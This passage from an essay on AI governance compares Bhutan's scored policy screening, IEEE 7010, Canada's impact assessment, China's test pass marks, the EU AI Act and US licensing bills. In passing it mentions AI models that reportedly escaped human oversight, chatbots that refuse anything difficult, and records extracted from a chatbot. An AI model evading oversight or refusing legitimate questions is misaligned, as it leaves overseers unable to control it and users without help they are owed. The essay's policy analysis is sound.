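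IEEE has since continued the work through its *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, which covers people's mental and physical well-being and the social, institutional and ecological conditions that sustain it, such as trust in institutions. Participants are to produce methods, indicators, practical guides and possible extensions of IEEE 7010, and can join pilot projects. The description lists no finished tool and gives the initiative no power to approve or refuse anything. The initiative aims to help organisations that already want to assess their systems.

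In 2020, Havrda and Rakova wanted to go further. They accepted the IEEE assessment as a basis but thought a single company would rarely have the money or expertise to do it properly. They proposed that governments or non-profits build shared testing and monitoring systems that companies could use for free. A company might, for example, launch its product in one of two similar regions and compare what happened to people in both. But using these systems would be voluntary, and at first only the company would see the results. An outside body would help measure the effects but have no say over the launch.

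### A government chatbot on Bhutan's form

IEEE 7010 has no scoring, so it can't show what would happen if someone kept Bhutan's form and applied it to an AI system. The following example uses invented scores to show this. A government plans a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and helps people fill in claims. For simplicity, the example assumes that all evaluators give the same scores, so one sheet gives the same result as the average.

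| Score | Variables | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (good) | 7 | 28 | Family: people spend fewer hours at government offices and more at home |
| 3 (no real effect) | 9 | 27 | Nature: the chatbot does not affect people's access to it |
| 2 (unknown) | 6 | 12 | Stress: nobody knows if claimants will find it easier or harder than talking to an official |
| 1 (harm) | 1 | 1 | Equity: better-off people get quicker answers, while people without smartphones wait longer |
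| Total | 23 | 68 | Threshold: 69 |

The chatbot fails by one point. To pass, it would need eight 4s, the number of its 2s plus twice the number of its 1s, but it has seven.

Suppose the ministry then tries the chatbot with a few hundred claimants and finds no appreciable effect on stress. The stress score rises from 2 to 3, bringing the total to 69, and the chatbot passes under the 2008 rule. It would need one more point under the stricter rule in the Gross National Happiness Commission's 2011 slides. The form is most useful in a case like this, because the low score prompted the ministry to study an effect it had not thought to study.

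But the chatbot has not changed, and people without smartphones still wait longer. The ministry could have added a telephone line with enough staff to keep waits short. If this removed the harm to equity, the equity score would rise from 1 to 3 and the total would be 70. The ministry could also have made a quick change for people without smartphones and not checked whether it helped. An honest evaluator might then move equity from "harm" to "do not know", which adds one point, the same as the study of stress. The chatbot would then pass at 69 even without that study, with seven unknown effects, including its effect on the people it was known to hurt.

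The form has no row for several of people's biggest worries about AI, including misuse and security. Someone might get the chatbot to coach them through false claims, or set up a copy that collects people's bank details. An attacker might get into the claimants' records. An evaluator could mention these risks under stress or economic security, but nothing on the form would prompt them to. Bhutan's tool was made for policies, which people can exploit but not hack. IEEE treats misuse as a separate principle alongside well-being and includes security and political manipulation in its list of effects to look out for.

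Supporters of the view can easily answer this by adding the rows. Havrda and Rakova propose an index of safety and security that could include fallback plans and measures of whether a system manipulates people's preferences or creates addictive behaviour. They would also track how easily users can get a person to review an automated decision. These would be good questions for a benefits chatbot. Some of their other suggestions are weaker. For self-driving cars, they would measure how safe people feel, but people can feel safe in a dangerous car.

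New rows would not be enough, though, because the scores would still offset each other. With one row added for misuse and one for security, the threshold rises to 75. Suppose the chatbot that scored 69 in the second round gets a 3 for misuse and a 1 for security because testers have extracted claimants' records from it. It now has 73 points and fails by two. If the ministry then adds two features that each raise another variable from 3 to 4, the chatbot passes at 75 with the records still exposed. To prevent this, the designers would have to change the scoring method as well as the questions. They would have to take security out of the total and make it a condition that every system must meet, much as Bhutan's finance ministry did with the yes-or-no questions in its spreadsheet for public-private partnerships.

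Scale is harder to fit into the checklist. Suppose the chatbot gives seriously wrong advice in one conversation out of a hundred. It misleads two people a month in a pilot with 200 monthly conversations, and 20,000 if the government uses it for all benefits and it handles two million. The evaluators could fill in identical sheets in both cases, because the boxes record only whether an effect is good or bad. Adding a row for the number of users wouldn't solve this. That row would count for at most two points below neutral, but the number of users affects the size of nearly every other harm and benefit on the form. The evaluators would need to score how large each effect is as well as whether it is good or bad, and the threshold of three points per variable would no longer make sense.

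### Who rewrites the questions

Tshiteem told Batra that other countries would need "a group of people to sit and look at this." He assumed that a government would do so on behalf of its voters. In Bhutan, a research institute wrote the original list and the Commission administered it, so a ministry that wanted a new mine could not simply replace the row on pollution with one it preferred. Under IEEE 7010, by contrast, the organisation that makes or uses the system picks the indicators and may adapt them.

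IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* acknowledges this problem, warning that engineers and company staff often misunderstand what affected people need, especially people very different from themselves. It recommends that those people help to define well-being and propose indicators, and it describes how such discussions can go wrong. Participants with more education or status may dominate, engineers may insist that technical matters are theirs alone to decide, and organisers may leave out activists for already holding a position. The suggested remedies include trained facilitators, allies for the less powerful participants, and invitations to critics of AI. These recommendations are sensible, but a developer in a hurry can skip them.

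Marsden shows how far the questions can be changed. On his blog, which a marketing agency sponsors, he suggests that companies replace the GNH variables with their own corporate values. His example is the carmaker Mazda, a client of the agency. Mazda's core vision is to "brighten people's lives through car ownership", and its values also cover the environment and safety. But Mazda chose those values, and people who live beside a busy road might have chosen others.

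He also gets the threshold wrong. He advises going ahead with any decision that scores above 50 per cent, which he takes to mean that it does more good than harm. But on Bhutan's scale, a decision with unknown effects on every value gets 50 per cent of the maximum, and a neutral one gets 75 per cent. With ten values, a decision that harmed six and helped four would score 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent, and go ahead under his rule, whereas Bhutan would require a score of 30.

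## The view that it works where a government screens its own AI systems

A narrower claim about Bhutan's tool is that it works where a government screens its own AI systems. A carmaker or a chatbot company can choose its own variables, but a welfare ministry answers to a government that can set them. Bhutan made the tool for proposals that ministries put to their own government, so its closest match in AI is a system that the state uses, such as a program that sorts visa applications. The centre of government can write the form, make every department fill it in and withhold permission, usually without a new law. An early check is also more necessary, because people who get a bad decision from the immigration department have no other department to apply to.

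Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. The requirement comes from the Treasury Board, the Cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. It took effect in April 2019, and departments had until April 2020 to comply, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*.

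### How Canada scores a system

The department completes the assessment itself through an online questionnaire, preferably with a team from several disciplines. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
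|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, groups it serves, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: what it can do, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether it can explain its results, whether it changes with use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: what kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: rights, dignity, health, income, ecosystems, reversibility | 20 | 52 |
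| Data: personal information, security, accuracy, bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The tool takes 15 per cent off the raw impact score only if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that.

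Suppose a department builds a program that decides claims for a disability benefit, and the program's raw score is 90. That is 53 per cent of 169, which puts it at Level III. Raising its mitigation points from 61 to 62 would qualify it for the deduction, which would lower its score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and move it to Level II.

The deduction can't lower a system by more than one level, and a Level IV system with a raw score above about 88 per cent stays at Level IV whatever its safeguards. This is much stricter than the offsetting in Bhutan's tool, where fourteen benefits could make up for seven harms. The Canadian score measures risks and safeguards, so adding a popular feature to a dangerous system doesn't improve its score.

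Adding up points can still understate a system's harm to people, though. The questions on impact are worth 52 of the 169 points. A system that got the worst score on all of them and no points for anything else would score 31 per cent and be placed at Level II, which the Secretariat defines as "moderate impact". Such a system would probably get points elsewhere, such as for the personal data it used. But the score gives slightly more weight to a system's data than to its effects on people.

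Canada and Bhutan also treat unknown answers in opposite ways. In Bhutan, an unknown effect scored one point worse than no effect. Canada tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is strict for questions about safeguards, where the lowest score gives the department the least credit, but lenient for questions about risk, where the lowest score is the most favourable. A department that has never studied whether its mistakes would be hard to reverse can therefore get a better score than one that has found they would be.

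One published assessment covers a machine-learning system for employment insurance. The system identifies files where recalculating a person's benefit would not change it, so that officers can focus on other claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it a raw score of 30 and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I. Officials probably used an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with maximums of 126 and 46. On that scale, the system scored 24 per cent for risk, and its 63 per cent for mitigation was too low for the deduction. Two more risk points would have put it over the 25 per cent limit for Level I.

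Level I did not require the department to tell people about the system or to have an outside expert review it. If a client asks about a file the program has set aside, an officer does the recalculation. That is a sensible safeguard against a wrong prediction, but people who don't know that a program has set their file aside have little reason to ask.

### What the score decides

The level determines the department's duties. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes these:

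| Level | Outside review before launch | Final decision in each case | Approval for the system to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system may make it | None |
| II | At least one expert | The system may make it | None |
| III | At least one expert | A person must make it | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

The reviewers can come from universities, other parts of government, non-profits or a hired firm. The department must publish their review or a summary, or it can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* proposes a process and roles to make the reviews more consistent. The requirements for staff training and public notice also become stricter at higher levels. Whatever a system's score, the department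 must test it for bias before launch, consult the department's lawyers, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

Canada revised the directive again in June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed, among other changes, a signed compliance report before launch and an annual public summary. Under the current guidance, the type of expert review and the amount of human involvement still depend on the system's impact level.

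Bhutan's tool had a pass mark, but no score makes a Canadian system fail. A system with every possible risk point would be at Level IV. Under the 2023 rules, it could go ahead if it met the duties for that level and the Treasury Board approved it.

The Canadian score avoids the hardest problem with Bhutan's arithmetic because it only has to sort systems roughly by risk, not determine whether the good outweighs the harm. If a system scores in the middle of a level, an error of a few points won't change its level, and someone at the top of government can still refuse the most dangerous systems.

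Near a boundary, a single point can change what a program is allowed to do. In the example of the disability benefit, the program with 61 mitigation points needs the deputy head's approval and can only recommend a decision for a person to make. With 62 points, it can refuse claims by itself and needs no special approval. Having a person make each decision may use up most of the savings the department hoped for. The department's officials, who fill in the form, therefore have a strong reason to find one more point.

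Bhutan had a better check on this, because the secretariat scored each draft too. In Canada, only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department. The deputy head who approves a Level III system is the civil servant who runs the department that wants to use it. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance and can help a department with its answers, but the procedure doesn't include a second scoring.

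Canada follows up on the first scoring better than Bhutan, whose protocol never sent evaluators back to the original score sheets. A Canadian department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, then again just before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the later version. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The guidance suggests more frequent updates for systems that affect many people or are at Level III or IV.

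### Which systems get an assessment

Departments were slow to submit assessments. In February 2021, ten months after the deadline, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. By April 2024 there were 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported 22 that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

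Those are small numbers for a national government, but they don't show how many departments broke the rule. In November 2025 Canada published a register of AI systems in the federal government. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 39 per cent of the systems, about 160, were in production and that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. Many of these systems need no assessment, and the register appeared more than a year after the count of 22, so dividing one number by the other would be misleading.

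The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that so many systems fall outside the rule because it covers about 97 institutions, and only software that makes or supports an "administrative decision", one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Within those limits, the rule applies even to a program that only summarises an applicant's file for an officer, and to a pilot if the results affect real clients. Since the 2023 changes in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it has also applied to internal services, so a department that filters job applicants with AI needs an assessment.

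But the rule does not apply to national security systems, though the guide encourages departments to comply as far as they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly changes them. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it, although tax decisions affect nearly everyone. Das and colleagues describe one of the agency's systems, which looks for fraudulent transactions in billions of historical records and in user access logs. A department that is covered can also ask a government review board for an exception after its own senior officials approve the request.

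The benefits chatbot from the earlier example might not have to be assessed either. The guide excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites. One that also helped them fill in claims would be a harder case, and its owners could argue that it made no decisions. If they were right, nobody would have to assess whether it made claimants more stressed or left people without smartphones waiting longer. Screening with Bhutan's variables would cover both effects, because the variables concern how people live as well as what officials decide about them.

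The quality of the assessments is harder to study than their coverage. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar, told Research Money that a questionnaire might be a weak instrument for evaluating systems and that the impact score left room for interpretation. Das and colleagues did not study the assessments, but they found a worrying pattern in how departments described their own systems in the register. Many entries covered tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classifying or summarising documents, but mentioned only speed and convenience. The entries also rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise failures. If officials answer the questionnaire in the same way, the scores will be too low. The answers are at least public. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists results for systems such as a mental health benefit for veterans and the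 software that recognised travellers' proof of vaccination.

The rule may also be less secure than it looks. The Treasury Board can penalise departments that ignore it, but Mabkhout, writing in a Canadian law journal, argues that such directives guide officials' discretion but are not truly binding in law. The end of the Commission showed that Bhutan's screening had a similar weakness. But Canada has so far expanded its tool, from 85 questions in an older version to 106 now. Consultation's share of the mitigation points has risen from 4 per cent (2 of 46) to 13 per cent.

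### Rules without a score in the United States and the Netherlands

The United States government has no scored questionnaire for its own AI, but it does require agencies to stop using "high-impact" systems that do not meet minimum practices. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set this rule in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place for each such system: testing it before deployment, writing an impact assessment, monitoring the results, training the people who oversee it and giving those affected a way to appeal.

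That is closer to a binding screen than anything at Canada's lower levels. However, an agency could do all of this for a system that made many people worse off, because the memorandum requires it to assess the harm but sets no limit on the total. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for one system. The officer must explain in writing why the practice would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations, report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and publish a summary. Since the officer works for the agency that wants the system, the strength of the rule depends heavily on how often officers grant waivers and whether anyone challenges them.

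The Netherlands has tried the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a method based on discussion of fundamental rights. After a series of pilots, a report from the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended wider use and a community where officials could share what they had learned. It also raised the question of how to coordinate assessments when several municipalities use the same algorithm. This problem did not arise with Bhutan's tool, because each national policy was screened as a single proposal. If twenty towns bought the same AI fraud detector, one shared assessment would save them work, but the effects could differ between a town that checks every alert by hand and one that stops payments automatically.

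The report also recommended clarifying how the method relates to other impact, risk and compliance assessments, including the rights assessment under the EU's AI Act. An official who has to complete several overlapping forms is likely to copy answers between them, which would make the assessment much less useful.

### Bhutan's own plans for AI

Bhutan's government now has many plans for AI that it could screen. The GovTech Agency's *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025) proposes virtual assistants across government services, automated service delivery and AI monitoring for traffic and public safety. Other proposals include medical diagnosis and models that help planners decide where to expand or relocate schools. Moving a school could change how much time families spend together, one of the screening tool's variables.

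The strategy's first guiding principle, "GNH-centric design", gives priority to applications that contribute to well-being across the four pillars of GNH. This could help officials choose between a diagnostic tool for rural clinics and a marketing tool for hotels, but it gives them no procedure for finding out what harm either might do. The strategy leaves that to the agencies, encouraging them to analyse risks and plan how to reduce them.

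It does list eight risks of its own, including job losses, cultural erosion, misinformation and environmental damage. Several of these match variables Bhutan has used in policy screening, but the list omits stress, loneliness and time with family.

According to the strategy, Bhutan has no comprehensive mechanisms for oversight, accountability or transparency in AI, and no measures to prevent risks such as bias, deepfakes and privacy breaches. To fill the gap, the strategy sets out plans for national guidelines for ethical and responsible AI, a review of existing laws, a national governing body for AI and the data governance framework that the government approved in July 2025.

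The strategy does not mention the Policy Screening Tool. Someone involved probably knew of it, since the agency consulted the Cabinet office that had inherited the Commission's policy reviewers. It was more likely left out because it did not suit AI systems. The protocol applied to public policies, so national guidelines on AI might have needed screening, but a chatbot bought by a ministry would have counted as a project, and officials hardly used the project checklists.

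The strategy uses a scale from Gartner, an American consulting firm, to measure progress. Bhutan aims to reach the fourth level, "Systemic", by the end of its current five-year plan. The strategy describes this level as sustained use of AI across organisations "with measurable business value."

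## The view that private AI systems need a regulator that can refuse them

A Bhutanese ministry could not override a score it disliked, because only drafts that the Commission had endorsed went to the Cabinet. A private company usually needs no such endorsement to deploy an AI system, and a voluntary standard like IEEE 7010 does not impose one. Supporters of licensing conclude that a checklist binds a company only if someone outside the company can refuse to approve its system.

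Proponents usually take as their model the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes a series of "approval gates" at which the developer must show that its drug is safe and effective. The FDA can demand trial results and patient data, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's summary.

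The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes two arguments for copying drug licensing. First, the threat of refusal is a stronger motive than a fine, because a rich technology company can budget for fines but a drug company cannot sell a drug without approval. Second, licensing produces knowledge. According to Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Bhutan's form had a weaker version of this incentive, since answering "do not know" lowered a proposal's score by one point, whereas a drug company that does not know may be unable to sell its product at all.

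### Who has to prove what

Tutt (2017), a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, developed an early version of this view for software. *An FDA for Algorithms* proposed that companies should need a federal agency's approval before selling or distributing certain algorithms. The company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would be in place against harmful misuse.

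He wanted most software to be exempt from this. His scale runs from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, through "grey box" algorithms, whose behaviour people can easily predict, to Type 2, "black box" algorithms, whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Above these come algorithms that match human intelligence and algorithms that improve themselves. The agency could leave the lower types alone, which in 2017 would have exempted nearly everything. Today's chatbots are all at least black boxes by his definition, so the agency would have to rely much more on how dangerous each use is.

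Tutt also suggests that a company might have to prove, for example, with 95 per cent statistical confidence, that its self-driving car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the figure for American roads in 2012. A company whose program screens job applicants would have to show, with the same confidence, that the program did not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20 per cent.

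The car standard is harder to meet than it looks. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of driving m miles without a fatal one is e^(−rm), where r is the true rate per mile. To rule out a rate of 1.13 per 100 million with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent, which gives

m = −ln(0.05) / (1.13 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 265 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 miles an hour would take about seven and a half years to cover that distance, and a single fatal accident would lengthen the trial. The agency would probably have to accept simulations or less direct evidence. It could also approve a system for limited use. Tutt's example is a cruise-control algorithm that the agency approves only for highways, with legal penalties for anyone who uses it elsewhere.

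He thinks leaving the problem to the courts would be too slow. It is often unclear who is responsible for an algorithm's mistake. One company may write the code, another may sell the training data, and a customer may adapt both for a purpose neither company imagined. Some harms are also small and spread over years, so no victim has much reason to sue.

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, go further on the burden of proof and would presume every high-risk system unlawful until its provider had justified it. They use "high-risk" roughly as the European Union's draft AI law did, to cover AI in regulated products such as cars and medical devices, and in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing, education and public benefits. To get a licence, the provider would have to show that the system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy,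 appropriateness and correctability.

Appropriateness is the requirement an engineer would be least likely to think of. A government might license face recognition for finding terrorists but refuse it for catching speeding drivers, even if the software worked equally well for both. Bhutan's evaluators had no way to record that a policy suited one purpose but was excessive for another.

The provider would have to meet all five requirements, so a strength in one could not make up for a failure in another. The invented benefits chatbot, which passed Bhutan's form with 75 points even though claimants' records were exposed, would fail here on security. Useful features could not make up for unknown effects either, because a provider that had not checked its system for discrimination could not prove that the system does not discriminate.

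Malgieri and Pasquale also argue for refusing harmful systems before launch because stopping them later can hurt their users. Once a product has become part of people's lives, a regulator may have to choose between causing that hurt and leaving a harmful system running. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but many people had come to depend on these services, and some were badly distressed to lose them.

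They admit that more work is needed on the grounds for refusing a licence and on the resources a licensing agency would need. These are large gaps. Nearly everyone supports requiring non-discrimination, but that support weakens once someone has to decide how large a difference between groups is too large. Tutt's figure of 20 per cent at least gives a company a threshold to test against.

### China's numerical pass marks

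China already has a system of this kind for chatbots and other services that generate text, images or sound. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Services used only by a company's own staff are exempt.

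The company tests its service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions and information about the training data. Officials there run their own tests and forward the application to the national office for a final review. The government calls this process "filing", and a service may not lawfully launch until it has completed it. An app that only connects to a registered model goes through a lighter provincial procedure.

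The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, though companies treat it as the specification they have to meet. It lists 31 risks:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image, promoting terrorism or obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health |
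| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating people's rights | 7 | Harming physical or mental health, reputation or privacy |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in a medical service |

The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 and at least 20 on each of the others. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The pass marks are:

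- At least 90 per cent of the answers to 1,000 questions, drawn at random from the main bank, must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer.

A company also may not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

This is the closest any country has come to applying a scored pass mark like Bhutan's to AI, and in some ways it is better. The evaluators judge answers the system has given instead of predicting how it will affect people. The three marks are separate, so a service can't offset dangerous answers with helpful ones. The last mark also guards against an easy way to cheat, which is to build a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult.

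But each average can still hide a service's failure on a particular risk. Suppose the main bank has exactly 2,000 questions, 50 of them about one risk, and the service fails all 50. A random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of these, so the service will still score about 97.5 per cent if its other answers are acceptable. It could fail every question on four such risks and still score about 90 per cent. The refusal test may also miss the problem, because it can include as few as 20 questions on each of the first 17 risks. A service that wrongly answered all 20 questions on one risk, in a test of 500, would still have refused 96 per cent. The officials' own tests might reveal the weakness.

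China's list also mostly covers the content of a system's answers. Someone could talk to an approved chatbot for six hours a day, see less of their family and never get an unacceptable answer. Bhutan's form, by contrast, had a row for time with family. China's list does include harm to mental health, but testing single answers is a poor way to find harm that develops over months of use.

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing, about 18 a month from the start of the rules, and the register has continued to grow. A large country can evidently put hundreds of services through a compulsory check. The strictness of the check is harder to judge, because the published lists include only the services that passed.

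### Who says yes in the European Union

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the four tiers of the European Union's AI Act. The Act prohibits some uses, regulates high-risk ones tightly, requires transparency for a third group and leaves the rest largely alone. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, but unlike in drug licensing, in most cases no regulator takes part.

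The provider, usually the developer, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit, the provider does this itself, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on its product. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, it needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's own assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body.

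Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must write down how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then notify the national authority of the results, but it does not have to wait for the authority's approval.

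Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants. The company assesses its own program and declares that it conforms. An ordinary private employer that buys it has no duty under Article 27 to write an assessment, because hiring is not one of the private uses the article covers. A public hospital that bought it would have to write one. In both cases, the buyer can start using the program to reject applicants without approval from anyone other than the seller and itself.

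Once a system is in use, authorities can make its provider correct or withdraw it. They can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its main duties. Malgieri and Pasquale wanted to supplement this kind of regulation because it begins only after people are using the system. They called the Commission's original proposal, which did not yet contain Article 27, a "timid" version of approval before launch, partly because providers would not have to publish their justifications.

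The assessments are also not compulsory yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but do not need permission to release them.

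### American developers still set their own limits

California and New York have concentrated on frontier models, the most capable ones. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

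These laws make a company's promises legally binding, which IEEE 7010 does not do, but the company writes the promises itself. A developer that promises to stop if a model fails a difficult test runs a greater legal risk than one that promises to "consider" the results. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue at which a company counts as large, so the AI Now Institute's point about companies budgeting for fines applies here.

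These laws also cover a much narrower range of harms than Bhutan's tool does. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with a federal draft, notes that in both states death, serious injury or property damage counts as a catastrophic risk only if it arises from a single incident. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly more stressed would not qualify.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Industry groups also objected to its milder successor. In a Stateline report republished by Kiowa County Press, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called that bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and complained that it was not tied to measurable standards. His second complaint is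 partly an argument for licensing, because a regulator that has to approve or refuse a model needs to state what it measures.

The US federal government already looks at AI models before release, but on terms the public cannot read. A presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials finished the framework in August 2026 and called it voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not published it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) described the framework as de facto licensing and said it was still unclear which models it covered.

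Both "voluntary" and "de facto licensing" may be accurate descriptions. A developer may have no legal duty to submit its model but still not dare to release one that the White House has objected to. To the developer, this could feel much like needing a licence, but with no published test to pass and no obvious way to appeal.

Pressure for a proper law grew during the autumn. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the California senator Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had already failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media. A few days later, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, including Consumer Reports, wrote to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for compulsory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They cited incidents that summer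 in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer, under its own framework | No approval needed | In force since January 2026 |
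| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer, under its own framework | No approval needed | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, whose approval every covered release would need | Announced 3 December, not law |
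| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, not law |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. If the regulator did nothing, a model would stay unreleased under MONITOR, as a Bhutanese draft policy did without the Commission's endorsement. If the government only had a power to block, the model could be released unless somebody decided to use that power, probably against a company that had already announced a launch date.

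Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would cover some of the incidents behind the September letter, which involved unreleased models. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

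Congress has been moving quickly in this direction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, called it "a visibility bill at heart", with audits, incident reports and an emergency power. That version would also have overridden some state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models in exchange for overriding state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. But only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it would need far more Republican support to pass.

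### Cost, delay and capture

People who oppose licensing mostly accept that some AI systems are dangerous, but they object that licensing would also delay useful ones. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary on the idea, lists AI that reads medical scans, flags rare diseases, matches patients to clinical trials and finds security flaws. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because a drug treats one disease while a model could speed up work across the economy.

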